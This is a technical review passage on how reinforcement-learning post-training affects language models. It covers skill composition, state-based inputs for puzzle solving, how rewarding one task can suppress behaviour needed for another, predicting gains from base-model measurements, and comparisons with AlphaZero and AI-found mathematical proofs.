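Extending a combination a model can already manage seems easier than finding a new one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (7 + 5) × (3 + 2) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with those nested to the right, such as 7 × (5 + (3 − 2)). Right-nested expressions may be harder because a model that writes from left to right must choose the outer operation before it has worked out the inner ones.

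*Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent. No teacher wrote solutions, but someone had to construct the combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills involved, but that practising those skills separately may not be enough to learn the combined tasks.

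These results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on whether the model ever completes a combined task during training. If each of two skills works 90 per cent of the time, a model that always tried to combine them would answer correctly 81 per cent of the time. If it tried to combine them only once in a million attempts, there would be almost no correct answers to reward, however reliable each skill was.

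### Showing the model the current state

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) suspect that part of the barrier comes from the model's input. A language model usually chooses its next move from the whole history of earlier moves. In a puzzle, the current board contains everything needed to choose the next move, and many histories lead to the same board. A model that sees only the moves has to learn that these histories are equivalent.

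The first experiment used a small lock with ten steps, in which any mistake sends the agent back to the start. A simple network given the current position learned the code within 30,000 training steps, but one given the list of past actions hadn't learned it after 800,000.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, rewarding only complete solutions. The table shows pass@128, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

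| Puzzle | Past moves only | Current board only | Past moves and boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98 → 97 | 100 → 98 | 96 → 96 |
| Sokoban | 22 → 4 | 28 → 81 | 61 → 67 |
| Futoshiki | 5 → 7 | 11 → 85 | 20 → 55 |

The gains for Sokoban and Futoshiki with the current board are among the clearest cases of pass@k rising at large $k$. The reward depended only on whether the model solved the puzzle. Scores that started close to 100 fell slightly.

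The result depended on more than reward. During training, the puzzle environment worked out the new board after every move. In the tests, this was done by a separate model that had supervised training on examples of moves and their results. Yuan and Xie also stopped the models from reasoning in writing, because a model that reasons step by step tends to predict the boards itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models allowed to write down the board need this change.

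Their theoretical bounds explain the advantage of using states instead of only past moves. With past moves only, the guarantee depends on how well training covers the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$. With states, it depends on how well training covers the states. But if the model that predicts the next state errs with probability $\varepsilon_P$, the bound on lost reward grows by $2H^3\varepsilon_P$. For 20 steps, this increase is 0.016 at an error rate of one in a million and 16 at one in a thousand, out of a possible total reward of 20. The method is better suited to tasks with a compact state that someone can compute reliably, such as a board or a set of program files, than to tasks where it's unclear what the state is.

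### How one reward can block another

Rewarding a model for one task can also remove behaviour that later training would depend on. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics and on following instructions that a program can check, such as those about length and format. After mathematics training, the share of attempts in which Qwen3-8B-Base followed the instructions rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model always succeeded or always failed on more prompts than before.

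Training on instructions made mathematical solutions harder to find, and the change was concentrated in the first few words of the models' responses. The models began to answer immediately instead of working step by step, and "Answer" became their most likely first word on AIME problems. When Wei and colleagues made the models begin with a step-by-step opening, the models solved more problems within 32 attempts. The models had therefore kept at least some of their mathematical ability but rarely started in a way that used it.

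This affected later training. When Wei and colleagues went on to reward mathematics, the share of prompts with both successes and failures fell from 33.6 to 1.6 per cent within 20 steps. GRPO can learn only from such prompts, and the model still failed every attempt on about half of all prompts. Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions beforehand only delayed the shift to immediate answers. A stronger KL penalty preserved mathematical performance but reduced the gains in following instructions. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But the results suggest that designers who train for several behaviours in turn should check what the model can still find by sampling, as well as its average score.

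### Predicting the gain from the base model

If the results of reinforcement learning depend so heavily on the pre-trained model, changing the pre-training should change the results. Qu reviews several experiments that test this. Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture of pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns the mixture had already established. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training and found that the gains depended on whether the tasks were near the limit of what the model could already do. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra pre-training on text with many examples of habits such as checking and backtracking. Reinforcement learning then kept improving the model, which had previously stopped getting better.

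Bansal and colleagues (2026), however, found that reinforcement learning could improve scores at large $k$ as well as at the first attempt when they applied it to unfinished models at various points in pre-training. The usual sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, instead narrowed the models' outputs. The sequence can't fully explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, because they also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments.

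Qu tries to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from two measurements of the base model: how often it produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs each necessary skill when told exactly what to do. If both are high, reward should make existing successes more frequent. If the model has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, it needs help combining them. If it lacks the skills, it needs more training before rewards can help much.

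To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each task required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. Three small models received supervised training on one or both operations and on up to 300 examples of combinations. All three then received the same reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@64, in per cent, on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

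| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

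Models that never combined the two operations learned nothing from the rewards, even if they carried out each operation almost perfectly. Gemma appears to be an exception, because it learned despite having solved none of the test problems beforehand. But Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

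The measure of complete solutions therefore predicted fairly well whether rewards would help, though a test set can miss successes that occur in training. The measure of separate skills did worse. Models given 300 combinations but no separate practice on G scored close to zero on G alone, yet they applied it correctly within combinations and improved with rewards. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring skills improves the prediction. It's also much harder to list the skills needed for a mathematical proof than those needed to rearrange a string.

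### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games. It began with random play, received a reward for winning and reached superhuman strength. Yuan and Xie take such systems as evidence that the ceiling comes from current methods for language models, not from reinforcement learning itself.

AlphaZero had a large advantage, however, because it played against itself. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so even as a beginner it won some of its games and could learn from them. A language model may fail at a hard problem a million times in a row. AlphaZero also had the exact rules, so it could look ahead from any position and train its network to prefer the moves that the search favoured. This gave it guidance at every move instead of only at the end of the game. It had a compact description of the position and at most 362 possible moves in Go, whereas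 a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

Reward can produce behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, if the learner has a realistic chance of success from the start and can simulate the consequences of its actions. The barrier theorems don't contradict this, because their worst cases have one correct response and no feedback before the end. Formal proof is closer to a game than some other tasks for language models, because a proof checker can verify each step exactly. But the checker doesn't supply an opponent of equal strength, so a model may never complete a proof that it could learn from.

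### New results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems, including some that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed, which they solved in runs by the research organisation Epoch AI. A model can't have copied a solution from its training data if nobody had solved the problem before, so these results are good evidence that language models can produce something new.

A new proof doesn't show where the model's ability to find it came from. A proof is new if nobody had written it before, but finding what reward added requires comparing the model with what it could do before it received any. In the earlier 40-step task, rewarded practice on shorter tasks could reduce the number of attempts needed for a solution from about $10^{12}$ for the base model to about eight. If a new proof came about this way, pre-training made every step available and reward made the whole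 proof reachable in practice. Both were necessary, but the proof would look the same if pre-training alone had made the steps reliable.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts as the trained model. Even then, a million failures wouldn't distinguish a base model success rate of one in a trillion from zero. A more informative experiment would measure how often each model gets individual steps right starting from a partly finished proof.
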